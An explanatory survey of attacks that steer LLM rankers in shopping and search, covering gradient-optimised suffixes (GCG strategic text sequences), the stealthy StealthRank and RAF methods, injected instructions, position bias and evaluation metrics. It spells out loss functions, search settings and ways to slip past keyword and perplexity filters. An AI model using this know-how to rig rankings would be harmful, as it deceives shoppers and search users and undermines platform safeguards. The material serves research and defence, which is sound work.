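# Steering the rankings that language models produce: gradient-based, injected-instruction and stealthy methods, and how well they transfer between models

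## How does a language model rank items, and what counts as steering it?

Shopping assistants, search engines and recommendation services now often use a large language model for the last step of ranking. The service finds a few candidate products or web pages for a query, copies their descriptions into a prompt, and asks the model to order them or pick the best. A model used this way is called an *LLM ranker*. Sellers and site owners usually write the descriptions themselves, and they gain when their item ranks first. Some therefore edit their text for the ranker as well as for human readers, a practice known as *generative engine optimisation*, after search engine optimisation. The edits range from rewriting a paragraph in a more confident tone to adding a string of characters that a program has computed from the model's gradients.

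### From ten descriptions to one order

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, use a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines. Each machine is one line of text that lists its name, description, price, customer rating, capacity and intended user. The FrenchPress Classic costs $29, the SingleServe Wonder $59, the QuickBrew Express $89 and the ColdBrew Master $199. A customer asks for an affordable machine.

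The prompt opens with the operator's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), which ask for a numbered list of recommendations. The ten product lines follow, and the customer's question comes last. A program joins these pieces into one text, which the model receives as a sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words). The model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₘ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the terms p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The ranking exists only in the written reply, so another program finds the first mention of each product name and ranks the products in that order.

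The model uses every token in every description to calculate which name follows "1." in its reply, so editing the ColdBrew Master's line can change the chance that this machine is listed first. With the catalogue unedited, the open model Llama-2 almost never listed the ColdBrew Master, presumably because of its $199 price, and usually put the QuickBrew Express second. After Kumar and Lakkaraju added an optimised string to the ColdBrew Master's line, Llama-2 put it at the top of a list of affordable machines.

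Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, wrote the same process as a function. A template T arranges the query Q, the documents D and the product names P into a prompt, and the model M turns the prompt into a response:

R = M(T(Q, D, P, U_T), U_M)

U_T stands for anything random in the template, such as the order of the documents, and U_M stands for the random sampling when the model generates its reply. Because of this randomness, an item has a distribution of ranks. A single reply is one draw from that distribution, and steering means shifting the distribution.

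### Listwise, pairwise and setwise ranking

The coffee machines are an example of *listwise* ranking, in which the model receives the whole list and produces the whole order. If a list is too long for one prompt, a program moves a window over it from back to front and has the model reorder the items in each window, as *A Zero-shot Explainable Doctor Ranking Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Some listwise systems rank the candidates by the probabilities the model assigns to their labels instead of having it write out the order, so no item can be left out.

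In *pairwise* ranking, the model compares two items and names the better one. Ten items form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the list length. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this growth as the method's main drawback. Sorting algorithms such as heapsort need fewer comparisons, especially when only the top few places matter. *Setwise* ranking reduces the number further by having the model pick the best item from a small set. A program repeats this with new sets until it has the order it needs.

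A model can also rank *pointwise*, scoring each item alone. This takes little compute, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) notes that it requires the model's raw token scores, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4. Pointwise ranking plays a small part in the literature on manipulation. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out because the injections studied there are designed to disrupt comparisons between items.

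### Position bias

A set of candidates has no order, but a prompt has to list them in one, and the ranker's output depends on that order. This is called *position bias*. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three passages for the query "what are shrews?". Passage 1 mentions shrews as the prey of cats, passage 2 says what a shrew is, and passage 3 describes how shrews find food. The right order is 2, 3, 1. A model that makes poor use of the middle of its input may rank them 3, 1, 2, putting the only passage that answers the question last.

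The same team looked for this pattern in real rankers by shuffling lists of twenty passages and counting how often the model reversed each pair of input positions. An unbiased ranker would reverse all pairs equally often. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than those at either end, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than those near the start. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to favour products placed earlier in the prompt. Because the bias differs between models, no fixed correction will work for all of them.

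An item's position in the input list can considerably affect its rank in the output. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) moved one item through all 25 places of an input list, changing nothing else. The item's mean output rank varied by 3.09 places and was best when the item started in an early-middle position. They then tried 50 random orders for each target and kept the best. On a film dataset, this reordering alone moved 12% of targets from outside the top five into it, although none of these films was relevant by the dataset's labels. On Amazon book data, the figure reached 57% for one model. Larger models in the same family did not consistently do better.

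All of this happened without any change to the descriptions, so an evaluation that uses one fixed order can mistake a lucky position for a strong edit. Kumar and Lakkaraju had a related problem when they optimised their strings for one fixed product order and then tested them over 200 random orders. The ColdBrew Master's rank improved in about 40% of the trials and stayed the same in about 60%. For the QuickBrew Express, losses were roughly as common as gains. Shuffling the products at every step of the optimisation made the advantage much more robust.

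Evaluations therefore need to shuffle the list and test the original and edited text in the same set of orders. In pairwise ranking, this means showing each pair both ways round. It is less clear how many orders are enough. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, measured how much rankings changed between two orders and tested whether this predicted the changes across four other orders. Across two models and two datasets, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28, so a ranking that is stable in two orders may still change in a third. The correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the set of four included both original orders, because the same measurement was then part of both the predictor and the outcome.

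### What the writer can and cannot change

In the standard threat model, the writer controls the text of one item, the *target item*, but cannot change the query, the operator's prompt, the competing descriptions or the order of the list. Kumar and Lakkaraju describe the vendor's own product page as the only component the vendor can control.

Most studies also assume that the target has already reached the ranker. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a retriever narrows a large collection to promising items, between 8 and 100 in practice, and the language model then reorders them. Its own tests use lists of 8 or 10. The assumption favours the attacker, because an edit could stop the retriever from finding the page, and the model would then never rank it. Pfrommer and colleagues limit this risk by allowing only small additions to a page. They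 report preliminary evidence that these additions barely change the page's *embedding*, the list of numbers that a retriever uses to match pages to queries.

Some experiments in this literature do not match a seller's situation. The reordering attack by Zhang and colleagues requires the attacker to submit the candidate list, which a seller does not do. In one of their two experiments, Yin and colleagues put instructions into all the non-relevant candidates at once, which measures how far a ranker's quality can fall but gives little indication of what one seller could gain.

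Within these limits, an edit steers the ranker if it changes the target's rank while everything else stays the same, regardless of motive or honesty. Both a rewrite that adds a useful fact and a string of nonsense can qualify. We can't distinguish them by rank alone, which is one reason studies also measure the quality of the resulting list and how the text looks.

### Three ways to classify a method

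The main families of attack are usually called gradient attacks, injected instructions and stealthy attacks. A method can belong to more than one family, because "gradient" describes what the attacker can access, "instruction" describes the form of the text, and "stealthy" describes a goal. For example, *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAF, which, like StealthRank, needs the model's gradients and is designed to produce text that does not stand out.

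Steering methods differ in three separate ways. The first is access to the model. *White-box* methods use its weights and gradients, while *black-box* methods either use the ranks returned for submitted lists or work without any access. The second is the kind of text used, which can be a string of tokens chosen without regard for meaning, an instruction to the ranker, or persuasive prose. The third is concealment, which only some methods are explicitly designed to achieve.

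| Method | Access to the ranker | Intended form of the text | Concealment an explicit aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic text sequence (the coffee machine strings) | Gradients | Token string | No |
| StealthRank | Gradients | Natural-looking prose | Yes |
| RAF | Gradients | Natural-looking prose | Yes |
| Fixed injected instruction | None | Instruction | No |
| Tree search (TAP), as first applied to ranking | Queries | Injected prompt | No |
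| Tree search (TAP), as adapted in GEO-BENCH | Queries | Persuasive prose | Yes |
| Rewriting in a set style | None | Persuasive or informative prose | No |

In tree search, an attacker model drafts texts and the ranker's output determines which drafts to refine. The method appears twice because it can produce different kinds of text. Pfrommer and colleagues used it to write prompt injections. In their shared benchmark, *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed the attacker model to write ordinary product copy.

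Someone with white-box access has a model's weights but may still not know the prompt that a shop wraps around the product list. Submitting queries to the shop's system, even without the weights, shows how each draft performs under that prompt, though not the prompt itself.

### How studies measure a change in rank

*Mean rank* is the target's average place over repeated trials, and lower is better. It is hard to compare across lists, since fourth place means one thing among five items and another among fifty. *Normalised rank gain* (NRG) corrects for the length of the list. If r_b and r_a are the target's ranks before and after the edit and L is the number of items, then

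NRG = (r_b − r_a) / (L − 1)

In a list of 10 items, the measure for a move from rank 8 to rank 2 is (8 − 2) / 9 ≈ 0.67. It is 1 for a move from last to first, 0 for no move, and negative for a fall. Nimase and colleagues compute it from the median rank over ten shuffled orders.

The highest possible average NRG depends on which items a study targets. If it targets each item in a ten-item list in turn, the average item starts in the middle and can rise only 4.5 places, so even a perfect method would average about 0.5. A study that promotes only the lowest-ranked items can come close to 1. Pfrommer and colleagues chose the lowest-ranked product in each category, and they also report gains as a share of the distance to the top. On that scale, the move from 8 to 2 covers six of seven possible places and scores 0.86.

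*Attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the target becomes the model's first choice, so a climb from tenth place to second counts as a failure. Yin and colleagues draw their targets from items that the ranker had not chosen before the edit, and they count only trials with a valid answer. Without the first rule, the rate includes items that were already winning. In GEO-BENCH, 9% of targets rank first with no edit. The success rate expected by chance also differs between paradigms. A ranker that answered at random would choose the target half the time in a pair, a quarter of the time in a set of four and a tenth of the time in a list of ten.

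These measures follow one item, whereas *nDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures the quality of the whole top ten. Each item has a relevance grade, usually from human assessors. The measure divides the grade at place i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results for places 1 to 10, and divides the sum by the highest value that any order could reach. Suppose only one document is relevant and it ranks first, so that nDCG@10 is 1. Lifting an irrelevant document above it lowers the score to 1/log₂3, or about 0.63, but lifting that irrelevant document from ninth place to second leaves the score at 1. Yin and colleagues stress that a high success rate need not mean a large loss of quality, because many successful edits only rearrange documents of equal relevance.

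*Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)). A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled strings score higher than ordinary prose. The score also depends heavily on which text is measured. In the StealthRank paper, Tang and colleagues scored the added text alone and reported 2,449 for strategic text sequences on the model Llama-3.1-8B. Xing and colleagues scored the description and the added text together and reported between 92 and 151 for the same method and model. The ordinary words of the description probably account for much of the difference.

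When a platform filters out suspicious descriptions, the relevant figure is the *residual gain*, which is the average rank gain when each flagged edit counts as a gain of zero.

### Why the starting point is 5.5, and when it is not

A mean rank of 4 can be judged only against the rank the item would have had without the edit. In a complete order of ten items, the ranks 1 to 10 each occur once and add up to 55. If every item is the target once, the average rank without any edit is therefore 55/10 = 5.5, whichever items the model favours. Xing and colleagues use this figure as their baseline. It relies on shuffling the items in the prompt, because if the target always stood last, each of the ten ranks would come from a different arrangement, and position bias could push their average away from 5.5. The figure also doesn't apply to a single chosen product, such as the QuickBrew Express, which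 starts near rank 2.

The ranks of ten items average 5.5 only if the model lists all of them. Kumar and Lakkaraju print a reply about coffee machines that names only three of ten products. They give an unlisted product a rank beyond the end of the list, and in GEO-BENCH that rank is L + 1, or 11 for ten items. With one item missing, the average rises to 5.6. With seven missing, it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 7 × 11) / 10 = 8.3. An edit that only gets a product mentioned can therefore appear to improve its rank by several places.

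This makes some published numbers hard to interpret. Xing and colleagues tested strategic text sequences on shuffled lists with four models and three product categories. All twelve mean ranks were between 5.59 and 6.91, worse than the supposed baseline. The strings may have pushed products down, or products missing from the rankings may have raised the true baseline. In the same paper, text optimised only for readability gave a mean rank of 5.81, which is weak evidence for the second explanation. Nimase and colleagues found the target missing from 3.6% of unedited rankings by Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, the average for a ten-item list would rise by between 0.04 and 0.2 places, depending on whether items go missing one at a time or whole replies fail. That is too little to explain 6.91, although the two teams used different prompts. Measuring each item's unedited rank in the same list orders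 avoids the problem.

### What can change between optimisation and use

An attacker tunes a text under one set of conditions, and the ranker processes it under another. *Transfer* is the share of the text's effect on the ranking that remains under the second set. The two sets can differ in four ways.

The **item order** changes whenever the retriever returns its results in a different sequence, and the coffee machine strings show that this alone can have a large effect. The **ranking prompt** changes because operators write their own instructions and format product lines differently, usually in ways the attacker can't see. The **model** changes when someone optimises a text on one open model (the *source model*) and uses it against another (the *victim model*). Much of this work optimises on open models with seven or eight billion parameters, while commercially important targets are often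 closed and far larger.

In a laboratory test, the model receives the edited description word for word. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a deployed search engine may process the page's HTML, split it into chunks and summarise them before passing anything to the model, so an added sentence may arrive shortened, reworded or not at all.

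## How do gradients find text that raises an item?

The string that Kumar and Lakkaraju added to the ColdBrew Master's line is a jumble of word fragments, brackets and symbols, but a program chose every token. They call such a string a *strategic text sequence*, and the white-box methods for steering LLM rankers began with it.

The program used *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), an algorithm that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for *jailbreaking* chat models, or getting them to answer requests they would normally refuse. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that in this original use, GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen affirmative phrase. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the same search but replaced the affirmative phrase with the first line of a product ranking.

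### A loss that stands in for rank

The program needs a score to compare two strings, and the target's rank is too coarse. The ColdBrew Master is not on the list at first, and most small changes to the string leave it off, so its rank doesn't show which changes helped a little. Rank also has no useful gradient because it jumps between whole numbers.

Kumar and Lakkaraju instead chose a target reply, "1. ColdBrew Master", and measured how improbable it was under the model. Let s be the added string, x(s) the full prompt with s in the machine's product line, and y₁, …, yₘ the tokens of the target reply. The loss is

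L(s) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x(s), y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

This is the *cross-entropy* between the model's output and the target reply. Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to one target token, given the tokens before it. The terms add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole target reply, so that probability is exp(−L). A loss of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%. Because the program supplies the target reply, it can compute all the terms in one pass through the model, without generating an answer. Xing and colleagues use the same loss in RAF but divide it by m, which makes targets of different lengths comparable and doesn't change which string is best for a given target.

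The loss is an imperfect measure of rank. It concerns only first place, so a string that lifts a coffee machine from tenth to second may lower the loss very little. The loss also depends on exact wording. In the reply that Kumar and Lakkaraju print, Llama-2 lists the ColdBrew Master as number 1, but it opens with a polite sentence instead of the target words.

### One round of the search

The search starts from a string of placeholder tokens, all asterisks, and improves it one token at a time. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed settings for a later use of the same algorithm, GCG, with a string of 30 tokens. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 960,000 ways to change a single token of that string. Testing them all would take about 960,000 passes through the model for one small improvement, so GCG uses the gradient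 to choose a few hundred to test.

The gradient is available because the model's input is numerical. A program can write each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for every other. Real text contains only zeros and ones, but the formula for the loss also has a value for fractions between them, so one can differentiate it. Let g(i, v) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token v at position i. Replacing the current token u with v changes the entry for u from 1 to 0 and the entry for v from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

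ΔL ≈ g(i, v) − g(i, u)

*HotFlip* (2017) used this kind of estimate to find single-character changes that mislead text classifiers. One backward pass yields the estimates for every position and every token. Without them, every possible swap would need its own forward pass, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out.

With the settings of Rao and colleagues, a round of GCG has four steps:

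1. The program runs the prompt and the target reply through the model, computes the loss, and works backwards to get g(i, v) for every position and token.
2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
3. It makes 512 trial copies of the string. In each copy it picks a position at random and puts in a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs every copy through the model, computes the true loss, and keeps the copy with the lowest.

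The winning copy is the starting string for the next round. (Kumar and Lakkaraju describe the shortlist as the tokens with the highest gradient. The algorithm ranks tokens by the negative of the gradient, since the loss has to fall.)

An example with invented numbers shows why the program needs both the estimate and the test. Suppose the string is a single token, an asterisk, and the loss is 4.0. There are three candidate tokens, and the shortlist holds two.

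| Token | Gradient g | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| * (current) | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| maple | −1.5 | −1.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| ledger | −0.9 | −1.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| seven | 0.8 | +0.6 | 4.6 | not tested |

"Maple" has the lowest estimated loss, but its true loss in the trial is 4.3, higher than the asterisk's 4.0. The program therefore keeps "ledger", which has a true loss of 3.1. This raises the probability of the target reply from exp(−4.0), about 1.8%, to exp(−3.1), about 4.5%.

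The estimate for "maple" was wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a swap replaces a whole token. The program can also miss a good token whose estimate is too pessimistic, because it tests only shortlisted tokens. If "seven" had a true loss of 2.5, the program would miss it in this round. In a longer string, the program has to recompute the gradients each round, since the effect of one token depends on its neighbours. The loss can rise between rounds, because the basic algorithm replaces the current string with the best trial even if that trial is worse.

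*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) combined a gradient shortlist with an exact test before GCG did. Its method works on one position at a time, while GCG spreads its trials over the whole string. The researchers wanted to find out what models know, and searched for words that would help a model classify film reviews. The words they found made no sense as English, but with them RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

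Most of the computing time goes into the trials. At 512 trials per round, a search of 2,000 rounds takes about a million forward passes, each with the whole product list in the prompt.

### The two coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the search for 2,000 iterations for each of two coffee machines, with Llama-2 as the ranker and the ten products in a fixed order. The $199 ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first within 100 iterations. The QuickBrew Express, which usually ranked second, dropped for a few iterations, then rose to first by iteration 1,000 and stayed there.

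They next collected 200 replies with each finished string and 200 without it. The ColdBrew Master came first in most of the replies with its string. The QuickBrew Express never ranked first without its string but often did with it. Every reply answered the same customer question about the same list in the same order, so apart from the string, the replies differed only through the model's random sampling. The results show that the strings worked reliably on one prompt, which is much weaker evidence than 200 independent successes.

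The strings did much worse when the products were in random order. The ColdBrew Master gained in only about 40% of runs, and the QuickBrew Express lost about as often as it gained. This happened because the search had fitted each string to one exact sequence of tokens, and shuffling the products changes the text around the string.

The ColdBrew Master was also unlisted to begin with, so it couldn't fall, while the QuickBrew Express was in second place and could rise by only one place but fall by many. A string that disturbed the ranking at random would therefore sometimes help the ColdBrew Master and mostly hurt the QuickBrew Express. The experiment compared the optimised string only with no string. A third condition, with a random string of the same length, would have shown how much of the 40% came from the optimisation.

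### Searching over shuffled lists

The repair was to shuffle the products during the search as well. If π is an order of the list and L(s, π) is the loss in that order, the aim becomes a string with a low average loss over all orders:

minimise over s: E_π[L(s, π)]

Ten products have 3,628,800 possible orders, far too many to average over, so Kumar and Lakkaraju drew one random order in each iteration and optimised the string for that order. A token that helps only when a certain rival is listed next to the target will probably be replaced in a later iteration, so the tokens that remain tend to be ones that help in most orders.

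For both machines, this greatly increased the share of runs in which the string helped. Runs in which it hurt became negligible for the ColdBrew Master and much rarer for the QuickBrew Express. A search of 2,000 iterations covers less than 0.1% of the possible orders, so nearly every order in the test was absent from the search. This is good evidence that the effect carries over to unseen orders of the same ten products.

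Judging each swap on a single order is still noisy, since a token can score best just because the order happened to suit it. Shin and colleagues reduced this risk in AutoPrompt by shortlisting candidate tokens on one batch of examples, testing them on another, and choosing the final prompt on a third set. A ranking attack could similarly average each trial over several orders, but this would take proportionally more computation.

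Shuffling the products protects a string only against changes in their order. Nimase and colleagues also shuffled the products during the search, but later measured an average NRG of just 0.013 for strategic text sequences under a ranking prompt the search had not used.

### One catalogue, one open model

The original evidence comes from two target products, one customer request, one system prompt and one model, Llama-2. The products were fictitious, so the model had no prior knowledge of the brands. That makes the effect of the string easier to isolate, but it doesn't show whether a string could overcome a model's existing preference for a well-known brand.

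The search does work outside this catalogue. Rao and colleagues, including Kumar and Lakkaraju, used it to detect peer reviews written by language models. They added a 30-token string to a scientific abstract or paper and optimised it so that a model's review would begin with a made-up citation. On 20 abstracts, the citation appeared in 70% of Llama-2's reviews after 2,000 iterations, 81% after 4,000 and 91% after 6,000. For Vicuna, the figures were 90%, 95% and 85%. The 2,000 iterations in the coffee machine experiment may therefore have been too few to show how well the method can work, although a longer search does not always produce a better string.

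GCG needs the model's weights, because the backward pass runs through them. It also uses so much memory that Rao and colleagues cut their prompts to 2,000 tokens to fit the search on an 80-gigabyte GPU. That limit leaves room for ten short product listings but usually not for ten full web pages.

A seller who wants to influence a closed model has to optimise a string on an open one and hope that it transfers. Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that transfer was possible, citing jailbreak research in which GCG strings had worked on black-box models such as GPT-4, but they did not test their own strings on any closed model. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence for rankings because a jailbreak string has to make the model comply, and the same agreeable opening suits many different requests, while a ranking string has to favour one product name over nine others in a particular prompt. A year later,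 Rao and colleagues called the method's effect on closed models an open question.

### Why the text is garbled

The program accepts any token that makes the target reply more probable, including fragments of code and pieces of foreign words, because the loss does not measure whether a person could read the string.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find garbled 20-token prompts that would make open models produce 800 chosen sentences. For sentences of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 71% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 91% on Vicuna. For sentences of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 10% and 20% respectively. They suggest that a garbled prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model relies more on what it has already written. Putting one product name at the top of a list would therefore be much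 easier than dictating all ten places.

On the Llama-2 models, the garbled prompts made the target sentences more probable than natural prompts did. A search restricted to readable text may therefore find less effective prompts.

Garbled strings also break easily. When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token from prompts that had worked, fewer than 20% still worked, and fewer than 3% did after they removed the punctuation. Their prompts were not part of a product list, so the rates may differ for ranking. Still, a shop that strips unusual symbols from descriptions, or a search engine that summarises pages, could disable a strategic text sequence unintentionally. Platforms can also look for these strings with a perplexity filter, since Nimase and colleagues found that the strings raised a description's perplexity about ninefold. To make the text less garbled, Xing and colleagues added a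 second loss to RAF that penalises tokens with low probability under the model, given the preceding text.

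## How are optimised texts made to look natural?

StealthRank and RAF (Rank Anything First) both use a model's gradients, but they also favour wording to which the model assigns a high probability. Tang and colleagues published StealthRank in 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, and Xing and colleagues presented RAF at ACL 2026. Both methods add a suffix of about 30 tokens to the target item's description. StealthRank represents each position in the suffix as a list of numbers, adjusts all the positions at once, and then converts the numbers to words, while RAF writes the suffix in real tokens from left to right.

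### StealthRank's three terms

StealthRank builds on COLD decoding, a 2022 method for generating text under constraints. Such methods give each text an *energy*, a number that is low when the text has the desired properties, and search for a text with low energy. For a suffix y, Tang and colleagues use a weighted sum of three terms:

E(y) = λ₁ E_rank(y) + λ₂ E_flu(y) + λ₃ E_ngram(y)

The weights are 50 for ranking, 1 for fluency and 5 for banned words.

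The ranking term is the GCG loss, with z standing for the desired opening of the reply:

E_rank(y) = −log p(z | y)

The fluency term compares the suffix with the model's own predictions. During the search, each position i holds a probability distribution qᵢ over the whole vocabulary instead of a single token. The model, given the preceding text, has its own prediction for that position, and the term is the cross-entropy between the two:

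E_flu(y) = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) log qᵢ(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is smallest when qᵢ equals the model's prediction, so a suffix that puts most of its weight on an improbable token scores badly.

The third term measures how much the suffix overlaps in *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) with a list of seven words and 22 phrases, such as "top choice" and "must recommend", that a keyword filter might look for. The printed formula is E_ngram(y) = −match(y, list). Minimising this with a positive weight would reward the listed words and phrases, but the stated aim and the test results both fit a penalty, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

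### Moving numbers instead of swapping tokens

For each position, StealthRank stores a real-valued score, called a *logit*, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits at position i into the distribution qᵢ. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 30-token suffix becomes a table of about 3.8 million numbers. A language model can process this table because its first layer normally replaces each token with a vector, and a program can supply a weighted average of these vectors instead. The gradient of the energy then shows how to change every number in the table.

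The program gets its first table from the model itself, by giving it the product description and asking for text that would rank the product first. This means the search begins with something fairly fluent. Each round then updates the table ỹ as follows:

ỹ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾ − η ∇E(ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾) + ε⁽ⁿ⁾

The middle term moves the logits in the direction that lowers the energy, with a step size η of 0.03. The last term is random Gaussian noise. This procedure is called *Langevin dynamics*, after a physicist's equation for particles moved by a force and by collisions with molecules. The noise helps the search escape poor solutions that it could not leave by small steps alone. The noise starts at 0.1 and falls in four stages to 0.001 over 2,000 rounds.

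Suppose one position has a logit of 2.0 for "sturdy" and 1.5 for "quick", with gradients of +10 and −10. Ignoring the noise, one update changes the logits to 1.7 and 1.8. To produce text, the program picks the token with the highest logit at each position (*greedy decoding*), so the word here changes from "sturdy" to "quick". The same update can change words at many other positions, whereas a round of GCG changes one token.

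### StealthRank's own results

Tang and colleagues tested the method on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using two datasets. STSData contains the coffee machines from the first GCG experiments, plus ten books and ten cameras. Ragroll is a larger set of retail products. The table shows the target's mean rank in lists of ten items for STSData and eight for Ragroll.

| Dataset | Model | StealthRank | Tree search (TAP) | GCG string |
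|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| STSData | Mistral-7B | 1.46 | 4.30 | 5.40 |
| STSData | DeepSeek-7B | 2.10 | 2.10 | 4.50 |
| STSData | Vicuna-7B | 2.50 | 2.40 | 5.80 |
| Ragroll | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.98 | 2.84 | 5.18 |
| Ragroll | Mistral-7B | 1.87 | 2.07 | 4.29 |
| Ragroll | DeepSeek-7B | 2.15 | 2.44 | 3.64 |
| Ragroll | Vicuna-7B | 2.39 | 2.21 | 4.59 |

StealthRank beats the GCG strings in every row. It beats tree search in five rows, ties in one and loses in both rows for Vicuna. The GCG baseline tested only 20 trial strings per round, compared with 512 in the settings of Rao and colleagues. In the tree search runs, the small models often failed to produce output in the required format, so the team repeated those runs until the format was valid.

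The perplexity of the added text was between 51 and 110 for StealthRank, between 13 and 35 for tree search, and above 1,700 for the GCG strings. StealthRank's text is therefore far less garbled than GCG's but less fluent than text that a language model writes freely. (Some of the baseline figures for Ragroll may be copying errors. In the appendix, all eight baseline perplexities for laptops match those for the STSData cameras to the last digit.)

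On Llama-3.1-8B, 43% of StealthRank's final texts for STSData still contained a banned word or phrase, compared with 73% for tree search. StealthRank's share was 10% for coffee machines, 50% for cameras and 70% for books. The search penalises the same list of words and phrases that the test checks, so even a low share would show only that the texts avoid that list.

Tang and colleagues also changed the weights to see what each term contributes, but only on Llama-3.1-8B and the coffee machines, which had the fewest banned words in the main results.

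| Version | Mean rank | Perplexity | Texts with banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.2 ± 0.42 | 71.9 ± 21.4 | 6% |
| Ranking term only | 1.6 ± 1.26 | 60.4 ± 19.2 | 62% |
| High n-gram weight | 1.8 ± 0.92 | 115.2 ± 51.1 | 15% |
| High fluency weight, no n-gram term | 1.1 ± 0.32 | 59.3 ± 17.3 | 88% |

The last column covers only texts from after round 1,000 that got the target ranked first. The banned-word penalty has a clear effect, since most of these texts contain banned words without it. The benefit of the fluency term is much less clear. Perplexity was 60.4 with the ranking term alone and 59.3 with a strong fluency term added, a small difference compared with the spread. The fluent starting text may explain much of the readability. A larger n-gram weight produced more banned words than the standard setting, which Tang and colleagues do not explain. The differences in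 mean rank are too small, given the spread, to rank the four versions.

### What is lost when numbers become words

StealthRank's search optimises blends of words, and the result can get worse when each blend is replaced by a single word in the final text. This loss is called the *discretisation gap*. In the example above, the logits ended at 1.7 for "sturdy" and 1.8 for "quick". If the program divides them by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax, the position is about 27% "sturdy" and 73% "quick". The model processes a blend of the two words' vectors, and the search lowers the energy of that blend. Greedy decoding then replaces the blend with "quick" alone, which may have a much higher energy. The same happens at the other 29 positions, and each word also changes the context for the words after it.

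The fluency term may widen the gap. When the model gives many next words a reasonable probability, the term is lowest if qᵢ spreads its weight over all of them, so decoding discards more of that weight.

When Xing and colleagues ran StealthRank themselves, the loss of the continuous version kept falling until it converged, but the decoded text did not keep improving. For one book, the decoded suffix gave rank 7 at the start, rank 1 at iteration 299 and rank 9 at iteration 999, by which time it had broken down into fragments. For a coffee machine, the starting text gave rank 1 and the text at iteration 999 gave rank 11, the value assigned to a product missing from the list. A camera improved from rank 11 to rank 1 and stayed there. Xing and colleagues report that the best StealthRank texts often come from early in the search, so running it for longer does not solve the problem.

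Tang and colleagues found that small differences in the decoded text could matter just as much. In one run, a suffix for the SingleServe Wonder coffee machine put the product first. At the next evaluation, a single token in a garbled phrase about a grinder had changed, and the model left the product out of its list. They give a similar example for a camera and attribute it to one token, although the two printed suffixes differ in two words. If the list order or the random sampling also changed between evaluations, that may explain part of the difference. Even so, the examples suggest that a good rank in one trial is a poor guide to how the text will do in the next.

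### RAF writes one token at a time

RAF avoids the discretisation gap by computing its final losses on real tokens. Its two-stage search comes from a 2023 jailbreak method, AutoDAN, which also builds text from left to right. To choose the next token, RAF uses a target loss, L_tar (the GCG loss averaged over the reply's tokens), and a readability loss:

L_read(v) = −log p(v | description, suffix so far)

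RAF first makes a shortlist. Let g(v) be the gradient of the target loss for token v. The program scores every token in the vocabulary by

s(v) = −w₁ g(v) + log p(v | description, suffix so far)

and keeps the 512 with the highest scores, with w₁ set to 300. (The printed algorithm has a plus sign before the gradient, which would favour tokens that raise the loss.) One forward pass gives the exact readability of every token, so only the ranking part is an estimate.

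The program then tries each of the 512 tokens in the suffix and computes both losses exactly. It combines them as

L(v) = w_tar L_tar(v) + w_read L_read(v)

where w_tar is 40. The readability weight depends on how certain the model is about the next word:

w_read = β (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the *entropy* of the model's prediction, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is near zero if one word is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads over more words. H_max, the highest value H can take, is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and β is 2. RAF thus weights readability heavily where an odd word would stand out, and more lightly where many words would fit. Nimase and colleagues list an entropy parameter of 3 for their runs of the released code, so the code may weight readability more than the paper's formula.

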